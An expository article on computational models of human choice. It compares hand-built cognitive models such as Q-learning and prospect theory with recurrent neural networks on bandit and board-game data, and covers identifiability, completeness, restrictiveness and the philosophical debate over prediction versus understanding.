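# Interpretable cognitive models and large neural networks: accuracy, readability and tests of what a learned mapping does

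## The two kinds of model and the task they share

A computational model of behaviour is a set of equations that takes in what has happened to a person or animal so far and gives a probability for each thing they might do next. Psychologists and neuroscientists build such models to work out how people learn, remember and choose. Traditionally, they write the equations by hand from a theory of mental processes and leave in a few adjustable numbers, each with a meaning fixed in advance, such as how fast someone learns or how consistently they pick what they think is best. These are called cognitive models. More recently, researchers have also fitted neural networks to the same data. These can be called flexible networks, because they have far more adjustable numbers and nobody assigns a psychological role to any of them. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, estimate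 that cognitive models usually have between 1 and 10 adjustable numbers and deep networks between a thousand and a billion.

The networks often predict behaviour better than the cognitive models, but the cognitive models are easier to interpret. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can name its parts, predict its behaviour from them, and predict what happens when one of them changes.

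### A bandit task

Much of the comparison between the two kinds of model has used bandit tasks, in which a person chooses repeatedly among a few options and can learn their rewards only by trying them. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues ran a four-option version online with 862 people and kept 617,871 valid trials. On each trial, the person saw four pictures, had four seconds to choose one by pressing one of four keys, and then saw how many points, from 1 to 100, the choice had earned. Each block had 150 trials.

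Each option had a hidden average payoff that changed by a small random step on every trial (standard deviation 2.8 points), with a slight pull back towards 50, and the actual reward varied around that average. An option that was best at trial 20 could be mediocre by trial 80, so people had to keep checking the others, risking a poor payoff each time. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) explains that someone who only exploits the best known option cannot adapt when it declines, while someone who explores too much gives up reward.

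In *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022) analysed a very similar dataset from 965 people. They chose the task because its input is tiny, one choice and one number per trial, but what people do with it is fairly complicated. Each participant faced one of three payoff schedules. Eckstein and colleagues drew a new schedule for every person and block, and considered that variety crucial because it gives a flexible model more kinds of situation to learn from.

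### Q-learning, worked through

The standard cognitive model for this task is Q-learning, which came out of artificial intelligence research. It keeps one number per option, Q(a), an estimate of the reward that option a will bring. After each choice it compares the reward r with the estimate for the chosen option. The difference is the prediction error:

δ = r − Q(a)

The estimate then moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward:

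Q(a) ← Q(a) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate and lies between 0 and 1. (Psychologists also call this update the Rescorla–Wagner rule, as Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, do in their tutorial.) A second equation, the softmax rule, turns the estimates into choice probabilities:

p(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σᵢ exp(βQ(i))

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the model picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the option with the highest estimate.

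Suppose an option estimated at 50 points yields 70 on one trial, and α is 0.3. The prediction error is 20, so the estimate rises by 0.3 × 20 = 6, to 56. If there is one other option, still estimated at 50, and β is 0.1, the 6-point gap times β is 0.6. The softmax rule then gives the first option a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or about 0.65. With three other options at 50, as in the four-option task, the probability would be about 0.38.

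The accuracy of that prediction depends on what the person does next. The standard measure of misfit is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual response. If the person picks the option at 56, the model scores −ln 0.65, about 0.44. If they pick the rival, it scores about 1.04. Lower scores are better, and the scores add up over trials. Guessing evenly among four options scores ln 4, about 1.39, on every trial. To fit the model, a researcher searches for the α and β that minimize the total.

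The effects of changing this model are easy to predict. With the learning rate doubled to 0.6, the same reward moves the estimate to 62 and the probability to about 0.77. Old rewards also lose influence faster, because each new one replaces more of the estimate.

One clear limit is that the model treats some different reward histories alike. Starting from 50 with α = 0.3, a reward of 70 followed by one of 56 leaves the estimate at 56. So does a reward of 50 followed by one of 70. The model's later behavior is the same in both cases, even though the payoff fell in the first and rose in the second. Researchers who think people do better than this, or just differently, add parts to the model. Eckstein and colleagues compared 48 variants and settled on one with six parameters. Besides α and β, it has a rate at which estimates fade, a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice regardless of its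 reward, a starting value, and a constant bias in the update. Each of these is a separate hypothesis that a researcher had to think of before adding it to the model.

### Recurrent networks

A neural network is built from units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed curve. In a recurrent network the units also receive their own activity from the previous step, so the past can affect the present. For the four-option task the inputs are five numbers: four that mark which option the person chose, with a 1 for that option and 0 for the rest, and one for the reward. The network's internal state on trial t is then

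s_t = tanh(W x_t + U s_{t−1} + b)

where x_t holds the five inputs, W and U are grids of weights, b holds the biases, and tanh is a curve that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. (Eckstein and colleagues print this equation without the U term in their methods, though their main text describes the feedback.) A last layer converts the state into one score per option, and the same softmax rule converts the scores into probabilities.

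Nothing in that equation corresponds to a value, a learning rate or a prediction error, so anything like them in the fitted network is a result of the fitting.

Plain recurrent networks are poor at holding on to something over many steps, since every step rewrites the whole state. The long short-term memory unit, or LSTM, deals with this by giving each unit a separate store and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh on every trial. The forget gate sets how much of the stored value survives, the input gate how much new material enters, and the output gate how much of the store reaches the rest of the network. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, write the central step as

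c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t × (new material)

with c for the store, f for the forget gate and i for the input gate. The Q-learning update has the same shape. Rearranged, it reads Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr, which at α = 0.3 is a store whose forget gate is stuck at 0.7 and whose input gate is stuck at 0.3. In an LSTM both can vary with what has just happened.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design without the separate store. Its update gate balances the old state against new material, much as α does, and its reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into computing that new material.

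An LSTM layer needs four sets of weights, one per gate and one for the new material. With five inputs and 64 units, the size that Fintz and colleagues used, each set has 64 × (64 + 5) weights and 64 biases, so the layer has 4 × (64 × 69 + 64) = 17,920 parameters, compared with two for simple Q-learning. Smaller networks can be enough for simpler tasks. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted networks with 190, 580 or 1,960 parameters, including output weights, to a two-option bandit.

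### Parameters and state variables

Parameters are numbers that are set by fitting and then stay fixed, while state variables change from trial to trial and hold information from earlier trials. In Q-learning, α and β are parameters and the four Q values are state variables. In a network, the parameters are the weights and biases, and the state is the activity of the units and, in an LSTM, the contents of the memory cells.

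| Model | Parameters | State variables |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Q-learning, four options | 2 | 4 |
| Plain recurrent layer, 64 units | 4,480 | 64 |
| GRU layer, 64 units | 13,440 | 64 |
| LSTM layer, 64 units | 17,920 | 128 |

(The network rows assume five inputs and leave out the output layer, which adds 260 parameters in each case.)

"Learning" can therefore mean either fitting, which changes the parameters slowly over a whole dataset, or finding out which option brings reward, which changes only the state and takes a few trials. Dezfouli and colleagues froze all their networks' weights after training, and the predictions still changed from trial to trial in response to choices and rewards. The table also shows that the number of parameters is a bad guide to how much information a model carries between trials. The LSTM layer has almost 9,000 times as many parameters as the Q-learner but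 carries over only 32 times as many numbers.

### Playing well and copying people

Researchers can train the same network to earn points or to reproduce what people did, and use the results to answer different questions. Tuzsus and colleagues trained 24 network designs to earn points in the four-option drifting task, then compared them with 31 men who had played it. The best design reached human-level performance, but only the men favoured options whose payoff they were uncertain about.

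Eckstein, Dezfouli, Fintz and their colleagues trained networks to predict people's choices, good or bad. If people keep pressing a key out of habit when it is no longer rewarded, a network trained this way scores worse unless it predicts the habit. Dezfouli and colleagues wanted their networks to behave like the participants even when the participants played badly. The networks did favour the better option, because the participants did. Networks that imitate people bear most directly on cognitive models, since a fitted Q-learner also predicts a person's next choice from their history.

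### Scoring models of different size

A model with 17,920 parameters can fit the choices used to train it very closely, partly by fitting chance patterns that will not recur, so a score on those choices favours larger models. Computing the negative log-likelihood on data held out from fitting corrects for this. Chance patterns learned in training don't help on held-out data and usually hurt, so extra parameters improve the score only if they capture something that repeats. A two-parameter model can then be compared with a 17,920-parameter one without an explicit penalty for size.

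Eckstein and colleagues split their data by person. They fitted every model to 690 people, used another 86 to choose settings such as the number of units, and reported scores on a final 86. The separate group for choosing settings matters because picking the settings that score best on the test data is a way of fitting the test data. Dezfouli and colleagues left out one person at a time. Because they had only 101 participants, they used the same people to choose the network's size and to score it, which can make the network's score somewhat too high.

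Researchers can also hold out some of each person's trials and predict those from the rest. This tests whether a model has captured that individual, whereas holding out people tests whether it has captured something they share. Dezfouli and colleagues point out a problem with scoring on new people. A network may detect from someone's early choices that they are, for instance, a fast learner, and use that to predict their later ones, which a Q-learner with one α for everybody cannot do. Some of a network's advantage may then come from sorting people into types, which is presumably not part of how anyone does the task. Eckstein and colleagues ran extra analyses and concluded that this did not explain their main results, but they did not rule out some contribution.

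The accuracy percentages in Eckstein and colleagues and in Fintz and colleagues also should not be compared directly, because they measure different things. Eckstein and colleagues convert the negative log-likelihood into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the choices people made. For their Q-learner, Fintz and colleagues report how often people chose the option with the highest value. The worked trial above would score 65% on the first measure and count as a hit on the second.

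No model can reach a negative log-likelihood of zero on real people, because people do not always respond the same way to the same situation. The best score this variability allows is called the noise ceiling. If someone in a certain situation picks one of two options 80% of the time, a perfect model assigns that option a probability of 0.8 and still averages a negative log-likelihood of about 0.50. Experimenters can measure the variability when they can repeat a stimulus, but not in a bandit task, where every trial follows a different history. Researchers therefore often use a flexible network's score as a stand-in for the noise ceiling. Dezfouli and colleagues recommend it as a baseline, arguing that modellers otherwise tend to attribute whatever their model misses to human randomness.

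A network that predicts better than a cognitive model shows that the model missed something predictable, but one that does no better doesn't show that the model missed nothing, because a larger network or one trained on more data might still predict better. Eckstein and colleagues treat their network's accuracy as an upper bound. Other architectures gave them similar results, but the network's lead over Q-learning also grew as they added training data.

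### Mapping and mechanism

All these scores assess a model's mapping, the function from past choices and rewards to the probability of each response. They do not directly assess its mechanism, the internal steps and variables that compute the function. Suppose a model stores every reward received from each option and, before each choice, takes a weighted average in which the latest reward has weight 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on back to the starting value. Its predictions would match those of Q-learning with α = 0.3 on every trial of any experiment, although it stores a growing list of rewards where Q-learning stores one number per option. Choice data therefore could not distinguish the two models. Ma and Peters point out that many different computations can solve the same task, and more of them when the task is simple, as a bandit task is.

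Two questions remain open. The first is whether better prediction must mean less understanding. Fintz and colleagues treat flexibility and interpretability as contradictory goals, but others dispute this. The second is whether the agreements and disagreements between a Q-learner and a network run on the same trials can show what the network computes, or only how closely the two mappings match on the histories in the dataset.

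## Why constraints make a model readable, and whether accuracy must suffer

Anyone who knows the Q-learning equations can predict some of what the model will do without calculating anything. If the reward from option A exceeds the model's estimate for A, the model becomes more likely to choose A again. The relative odds of B and C do not change, because the softmax rule makes their ratio exp(β(Q(b) − Q(c))), and a reward from A changes neither estimate. Both statements hold for every positive learning rate and inverse temperature.

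People can break both rules. Someone may decide that an option that has just given a poor reward is due a good one, and go back to it. Someone else may take a good reward from A as a hint that the picture next to it is worth trying too. Simple Q-learning can't fit either person, whatever the values of α and β. Restrictions like these are a large part of why the model is easy to interpret. They hold whatever the data are, so a reader knows them before the fitting starts.

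Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes fitting as a search through a set of allowed mappings. Machine-learning researchers search a very large set, while economists search a small one whose members all share a structure, so the best-fitting mapping has that structure too. Her example is a model of the sure payment a person would value as much as a gamble. It raises each prize to a power c, averages the results weighted by their probabilities, and raises that average to the power 1/c. With c = 1, a coin flip for 100 or nothing is worth 50. With c = 0.5 it is worth (0.5 × 10)² = 25, so a c below 1 means that the person dislikes risk. The model cannot represent someone who misjudges the probabilities, or whose attitude to risk differs between gains and losses. A neural network could fit such people's valuations, but the quantities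 it computes along the way usually don't match any concept economists have named.

It also matters how the parts of a model connect. The learning rate appears in one line of Q-learning and affects choices only through the estimates, so a reader can follow a change in α from the estimate to the choice. The estimates are also all that the model remembers. A researcher can plot the four of them over a block and see why the model favoured option C at trial 80. In a recurrent network, each unit's activity feeds into the other units on the next trial, and nobody has said in advance what any unit is for. (A network can have many weights and still carry only a few numbers between trials, and then a researcher can at least plot its memory.)

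The modeller decides what each parameter represents, though, and real people may not behave as the model assumes. Suppose someone tends to repeat their last choice out of habit, and the model has no term for habit. Fitting the model will then adjust α and β to reproduce the habit as closely as possible, and the number labelled "learning rate" will partly measure habit. The model is still easy to interpret, but a researcher who takes the label at face value will misread the person.

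### Parameters that the data cannot separate

Readers can misinterpret a model's parameters even when the model is exactly right. A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value, which requires different values to give noticeably different predictions. The two parameters of Q-learning are often not identifiable.

In the earlier example, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a reward of 70 raised one of two estimates from 50 to 56 and gave that option a probability of 0.65. If α is doubled to 0.6 and β is halved to 0.05, the estimate rises by 12 instead of 6, but the probability is still 0.65, because on this trial it depends only on the product αβ.

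With more rewards the two parameters start to come apart. If r₁ is the latest reward from an option, r₂ the one before it and so on, then

β(Q(a) − 50) = αβ[(r₁ − 50) + (1 − α)(r₂ − 50) + (1 − α)²(r₃ − 50) + …]

The product αβ scales the whole sum, and α sets how quickly older rewards fade. After two rewards of 70 in a row, the first pair of values gives a probability of 0.73 and the second pair gives 0.70. That is a very small difference to detect from choices. If all 150 trials in a block were like this one, the total negative log-likelihood would be near 87, and on average it would be only about 0.5 lower for the true values, a gap that chance could easily reverse.

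A researcher could therefore fit α = 0.6 and β = 0.05 to someone whose real values are 0.3 and 0.1. The researcher would then describe a fast learner who chooses erratically, when the person actually learns slowly and chooses more consistently. In a comparison of patients with healthy volunteers, the researcher could mistake a difference in one parameter for a difference in the other.

The severity of the problem depends on the experiment and the participant. If an option pays 70 many times in a row, both estimates settle near 70 and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, which are easy to tell apart. A person who keeps switching gives the researcher few such runs. In other models, no experiment would help, however much data it produced. Suppose a modeller adds a "reward sensitivity" ρ, so that the prediction error becomes ρr − Q(a), and starts all the estimates at zero. Doubling ρ doubles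 every estimate, and halving β then cancels the change exactly, so the modeller has to fix either ρ or β.

The usual check is a recovery test, which Wilson and Collins include among their ten rules. The researcher picks values for α and β, simulates choices from the model on the planned task with the planned number of trials, fits the model to those choices, and compares the fitted values with the originals. Repeating this over a range of values shows which parameters can be recovered accurately and which trade off. Researchers can test model comparison the same way, by simulating choices from one model, fitting several models to them, and checking whether the comparison picks the one that generated the choices. A good result shows that the method would work if people were Q-learners, but it doesn't test whether they are.

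The fitting method can also affect a model's parameter estimates. In *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues compared two methods on ten bandit datasets from humans and animals. They tested Nelder–Mead, the field's standard search procedure, which tries a handful of settings and repeatedly replaces the worst, against a pipeline built on neural networks and modern optimisation techniques. The two methods predicted choices about equally well but gave different parameter values. The pipeline was better at recovering known values from small datasets, and its estimates for the same individual were more consistent across measurements. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a fitted learning rate is correct, even in an interpretable model.

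### Why counting parameters misleads

Small models are easier to interpret, but the number of parameters can be a very poor measure of a model's simplicity. In "One parameter is always enough" (2018), Steven Piantadosi gave an elementary equation with a single parameter that can fit any set of points as closely as one likes. Boué (2019) explains the construction step by step in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*.

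For example, in decimal notation, the data 0.52, 0.07 and 0.91 can be stored in a single number, θ = 0.520791, by writing their digits one after another. The first two digits after the decimal point give the first data point. Multiplying θ by 100 and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.0791, whose first two decimal digits give the second. Repeating this step leaves 0.91, the third. A longer dataset just needs more digits.

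Boué works in binary, where doubling a number and dropping the whole part shifts its digits one place to the left. If each data point takes up τ binary digits, τ doublings bring the next point to the front. He then replaces this jumpy rule with a smooth one:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √θ)

Here x is 0 for the first point, 1 for the second, and so on. With suitable values of θ, the formula produces drawings of animals, a recording of a man saying "Hello world", and small colour pictures of ships and frogs.

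All the information is in the digits of θ. A thousand data points at 8 binary digits each need 8,000 binary digits, or about 2,400 decimal ones. One person's block of 150 choices among four options would need only 300 binary digits, or about 90 decimal ones. A one-parameter model could then reproduce the whole block without a mistake, but its prediction for trial 151 would depend on whatever digits happened to come next. Testing the model on held-out data would immediately reveal this flaw. By contrast, a learning rate needs only one or two digits, and a small error in it changes the predictions only slightly. The number of digits a model needs is a much better guide to its complexity than the number of parameters, and Boué recommends measures of this kind, which weigh a model's fit against the length of its description.

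Piantadosi's equation is not a plausible theory of behaviour, but plausible models with two or three parameters can also be more flexible than they look. Held-out data will not reveal this flexibility, because these models predict new responses well. It takes another kind of test to tell whether a model fits people because it is right or because it could fit almost anyone.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

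Economists have developed two measures for this purpose. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define completeness as the share of the achievable improvement in prediction that a model actually achieves:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

E_model is the model's average error with its best parameter values. E_naive is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing evenly. E_best is the lowest error any model could reach from the same inputs, which is the noise ceiling expressed as an error.

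Restrictiveness comes from Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*. The researcher invents many datasets at random, subject only to some basic requirements, and fits the model to each:

restrictiveness = average over invented datasets of D_model / D_naive

D_model is the distance between the invented data and the model's closest possible fit to them, and D_naive is the same distance for the crude rule. A model that can fit anything scores 0, and one that never improves on the crude rule scores 1. The distance is the mean squared difference for models that predict averages and the extra negative log-likelihood for models that predict probabilities.

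Suppose an experimenter finds that people repeat their last choice 80% of the time after a high reward and 40% after a low one. The crude rule predicts 50% in both cases. The model has one parameter, k, and predicts 50% + k after a high reward and 50% − k after a low one. Its best fit is k = 20%, which gives 70% and 30% and misses each figure by 10 points. Its mean squared error, beyond what human variability makes unavoidable, is 0.01. For the crude rule it is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05. Completeness is therefore (0.05 − 0.01)/0.05, or 80%.

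To measure restrictiveness, the experimenter fits the same model to data that nobody produced:

| Invented repeat rates (after high reward, after low reward) | Best k | D_model | D_naive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 40% | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 70%, 70% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 80%, 50% | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

These three average 0.5, and so does the full range of possible pairs if all are equally likely. The model would be 50% complete on random data and is 80% complete on the real data, so it has captured something about people. A rival model with a separate parameter for each kind of reward would fit any possible pair perfectly, so it would be 100% complete on the real data but have a restrictiveness of 0.

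Fudenberg, Gao and Liang applied both measures to cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people value gambles. It uses one parameter to make the value of money nonlinear and two more to reweight probabilities, so that a 1% chance can count for more than 1%. The data were 8,906 valuations of 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes. The crude rule, which values a gamble at its average payoff, had a mean squared error of 98.32. The theory's error was 63.75 and the best achievable was 61.87, so the theory was 95% complete. The raw error looks large only because different people value the same gamble differently.

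They then invented 100 sets of valuations, requiring only that each value lie between the two prizes and that a plainly better gamble never get a lower value. The theory's restrictiveness was just 0.29. In other words, it was on average 71% complete on data that no human being had produced. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that it contains some real structure beyond those basic requirements, but not very much. They also tested versions with fewer parameters:

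| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Money and both probability parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Money and one probability parameter | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Both probability parameters | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Money only | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Of the two versions with two parameters each, the one that distorts only probabilities fits data from real people better and random data worse. It looks like the better theory, which counting parameters could not have shown because both versions have the same number. The full model is four percentage points more complete than this version but a good deal less restrictive.

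Both measures depend on the researcher's choices. Restrictiveness depends on how the random data are drawn. When Fudenberg and colleagues made small changes to that procedure, the score for prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, which supports their claim that the theory is flexible but makes the second decimal place hard to trust. The score was 0.50 on gambles with three possible prizes. Completeness is calculated at a model's best parameter values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version for theories that also state how likely each parameter value is. A theory scores lower on this version if many of its likely values predict badly.

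Calculating completeness also requires an estimate of the lowest achievable error. When many people respond to the same gamble, researchers can estimate it from their average response. In a bandit task, they use the error of a flexible network instead. If that error is higher than the true minimum, the cognitive model looks more complete than it is. For example, if the error per trial is 1.39 for guessing, 1.00 for the cognitive model and 0.90 for the network, the model's estimated completeness is 80%. If the true minimum were 0.80, its completeness would be 66%.

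High completeness is not unusual for simple models of simple experiments. Liang lists several settings in which economic models predict almost as well as the best machine-learning models, including the valuation of two- and three-outcome gambles and average rates of cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But Fudenberg, Kleinberg and their co-authors found that when people tried to produce random sequences, like those from tossing a coin, the best existing model was only 24% complete, so it missed most of the predictable pattern.

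However, a restrictive model can still be hard to interpret. A trained network with its weights frozen has nothing left to fit, so it would match almost none of the invented datasets, but freezing the weights would make it no easier to interpret. A small set of possible mappings helps readers only if they can say what those mappings have in common.

### The dispute over understanding

Some philosophers think that the conflict between accuracy and understanding is more than a limitation of current models. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, applies a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt to models that predict how neurons respond to images or to intended movements. Under this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. The early models are intelligible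 in this sense. One for the motor cortex, for example, just adds up the directions that different neurons favour. The newer networks are not, although their predictions are more accurate.

She argues that the older models allow such recognition because scientists can draw them as circuits, their assumptions about what neurons encode are explicit, their output is roughly proportional to their input, and their function is written down. The networks are more accurate because they come closer to the complicated, nonlinear function that the neurons compute, but this makes them lose those features, which the simple models keep only by getting the function wrong.

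Chirimuuta argues that neural networks might become more intelligible if researchers learn to extract the functions from them, but would still be less intelligible than the models they replaced. Even if researchers could write out all of a network's equations, these would have far more terms than the older models, combined in nonlinear ways. Reading them would not give anyone a feel for how changing a variable changes the result.

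This argument depends on the function having no short description, but the length of a network's equations doesn't establish that. A researcher could set the 17,920 parameters of the LSTM layer described earlier so that it closely imitated two-parameter Q-learning. Its equations would fill many pages, but a reader who knew what it was doing could replace them with two lines. Whether trained networks also have such short descriptions is an empirical question.

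Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* describes a case where part of a large network turned out to be readable. Chris Olah and his collaborators studied how an image-recognition network detects curves. They found that more than 50,000 parameters carried out an algorithm that could be described in a few sentences, and they rebuilt that part of the network by hand. The result is encouraging, but curve detection is a small part of what the network does, and the rest may be harder to describe.

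Crook and Kästner also distinguish two problems that the word "opaque" covers. The first is that building a trained network does not supply an explanation, whereas writing a cognitive model does. The second is that the explanation may not be simple once researchers find it. Analysis can address the first problem but cannot make a complicated explanation simple, and Chirimuuta thinks this second problem will remain.

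They accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but they deny that scientists who use such models must therefore understand the brain less well. Scientists want to understand phenomena such as vision or memory, and they use models to do so. They hold that a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that the person can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a range of questions about it, and say how to change it.

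Crook and Kästner describe two scientists studying a system that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two predictors. He understands it perfectly, but it predicts badly. Alice's model uses five predictors and is accurate. She works out a weighted sum of four of them in her head, sometimes mixes up the weights, and always leaves out the fifth. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner conclude that she understands the system better, even though she only partly understands her model.

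The example is limited because Alice's model is a weighted sum. If she forgets one term, the others still mean the same thing, and her answer is only somewhat off. In a network, one quantity can reverse the effect of another. If the fifth factor determined whether the first four raised or lowered the result, leaving it out could make Alice's predictions worse than Bob's. Chirimuuta says that proportional, additive effects are one of the things that make a model intelligible, so the example assumes part of what the two sides dispute. Crook and Kästner do say that it is an empirical question whether complex models deepen understanding in practice.

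Researchers can also learn from networks without explaining how any one of them works. Crook and Kästner describe a study in which Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to hold items in memory. Some of the networks had connections that changed briefly during the task, and others did not. Both kinds could do the task despite distractions, but those with changing connections were less impaired when the researchers removed connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The comparison supports a hypothesis about working memory without explaining what individual units did.

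Another difficulty is not knowing how a model's internal structure relates to the thing it models, which the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls "link uncertainty". Even a complete explanation of a network fitted to human choices would not show whether people choose in the same way. Cognitive models have this problem too, as the earlier example of a stored list of rewards shows, but the researchers who build them at least start with a hypothesis about what each part stands for.

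The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questions whether interpretable models must be less accurate. Chirimuuta reports that Rudin has argued that interpretable models, including linear ones, sometimes match the accuracy of deep networks in software that makes decisions about people. Rudin and her colleagues also built image classifiers with interpretability constraints that performed about as well as ordinary ones. Chirimuuta replies that these results have little bearing on neuroscience. An image classifier can show which visual features influenced its answer, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know what function a neuron computes. This reply is stronger against the image classifiers than against the linear models, which are intelligible in exactly Chirimuuta's sense.

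Chirimuuta also limits the trade-off to systems that simple functions approximate badly, especially when researchers want to predict what those systems do in natural conditions. She suggests that the early models might have seemed perfectly adequate if neuroscientists had stayed with simple laboratory stimuli. A bandit task is very artificial, so a cognitive model that matched a network there would not refute her. Liang's nearly complete economic models don't refute her either, for the same reason.

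### Results that would favour each side

A lasting gap in accuracy would most favour Chirimuuta's view. Interpretable models would level off below the network on held-out data, even after researchers had searched widely for better ones, and the gap would grow as the task became more natural. Researchers who had analysed the network thoroughly would also still be unable to predict its responses. Her test makes this fairly easy to check, because it only involves showing modellers new inputs, asking them which way the network's output will move, and comparing their answers with what it does.

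Crook and Kästner accept that individual models may involve a trade-off between accuracy and readability, so a gap in accuracy would not count against their view. Their view needs cases in which a partial explanation of a network suggests a new hypothesis about people or brains, and a fresh experiment then confirms it. It would be in doubt if such hypotheses kept failing, or if users of simple models had already thought of all the successful ones.

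An interpretable model would support Rudin's position if it matched the network on the same held-out responses, with enough training data for the network to perform as well as it can. Choosing the interpretable model would then not reduce accuracy on that task. The match would be stronger evidence if the model was also restrictive and a recovery test showed that its parameters were identifiable. Otherwise, the model might score well because of its flexibility, or its parameters might support several incompatible accounts of the same person.

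## How much better networks predict the same choices

In the game 4-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to line up four wins. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) fitted a cognitive model and a set of neural networks to 82.8 million moves that 1.2 million people made against a computer in a phone app.

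Their cognitive model describes a player who thinks ahead. It scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. It then searches along the line of play that seems best for both sides, discarding low-scoring moves as it goes. On each move it leaves out some features at random to imitate lapses of attention. The networks, which have none of these components, take in the positions of both players' pieces and give a probability for each of the 36 squares.

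After the opening, most positions in the data occurred only once, so nobody could measure how consistently people respond to them. Kuperwajs and colleagues instead estimated the noise ceiling by training 25 networks of increasing size, up to 80 layers of 4,000 units, until making them larger hardly improved the score on held-out games. The largest network had an average negative log-likelihood of 1.87 per move, compared with 2.17 for the cognitive model. This means the network typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15%, and the cognitive model about 11%. The network's most probable move matched the person's move 41.7% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the cognitive model. This ceiling applies only to predictions from the current board, so a model that also used a player's earlier games might beat it.

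The cognitive model predicted a different move from the person's in about 2.7 million test positions, too many to read through. Many of the players' moves to which it gave the lowest probability were blunders, such as missing an immediate win, and the network hadn't predicted them either. So the researchers ranked positions by how far the model's probabilities were from the network's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and searched the top of the list by hand for patterns.

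They found three. People often opened in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. Adding a bias towards the corners on the first move improved the model's score very slightly.

In the second pattern, the model often attacked elsewhere instead of blocking when the opponent was about to win, a mistake that people did not make systematically. Attacking moves near the centre scored so highly that the model discarded the blocking move before working out what would happen without it. Nobody had noticed this interaction between the model's scoring and its search, despite extensive testing. An extra weight on immediate threats mostly fixed the problem.

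Third, people sometimes extended or blocked lines at the edge of the board that had no empty square left to complete them. Kuperwajs and colleagues added these "phantom features" to the model. The positions that had suggested the idea no longer stood out, but the new model did slightly worse on the test data than the previous one. They concluded they had no evidence that people use phantom features.

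The best version of the cognitive model improved on the original by 0.031 per move, about a tenth of the original's 0.30 gap to the network. The network had revealed a real flaw in the original model, but most of the network's advantage in prediction is still unexplained.

### Choices that look random

*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used networks to test whether one well-known kind of noise in people's choices is really random. In the Horizon Task, a person plays many short games with two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices of each game, and the person then makes either one free choice or six. Only in the longer games can the person use what they learn from the first free choice. On that choice in the longer games, people favour the machine they know less about, and their choices are more variable than in the shorter games. Psychologists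 call the second effect random exploration.

The standard model has three parameters. It takes the difference between the machines' average rewards so far, adds a bonus for the less familiar machine and a bias towards one side, and divides the total by a noise parameter. A logistic function, which is the softmax rule for two options, turns the result into a probability. If one machine is 8 points ahead and the bonus and bias are zero, the model chooses it 73% of the time when the noise parameter is 8 and 62% when it is 16. When the model is fitted to people's choices, the noise parameter is higher in the longer games. People may choose more randomly in those games, or they may follow a rule that the model can't represent.

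Luo and colleagues pooled 169,376 games from 1,392 people and compared this model with seven network designs. Their measure of fit was McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (model's negative log-likelihood) / (negative log-likelihood of a constant guess)

Guessing from how often people chose the right-hand machine alone gives a log loss of about 0.693 per choice. The logistic model reduced this to 0.543, a pseudo-R² of 0.217. The networks' pseudo-R² ranged from 0.312 to 0.385, and even the worst network, which had just two recurrent units, did much better than the logistic model. These values look low compared with ordinary R², but randomness in people's choices keeps even a perfect model below 1. If people had an 80% chance of picking the likelier of two options on every choice, a perfect model would reach only 0.28.

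The percentages of correct predictions give a more modest picture:

| Model | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, one fit for everybody | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks without participant's identity | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Logistic, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks with participant's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |

(The network figures are averages over designs.)

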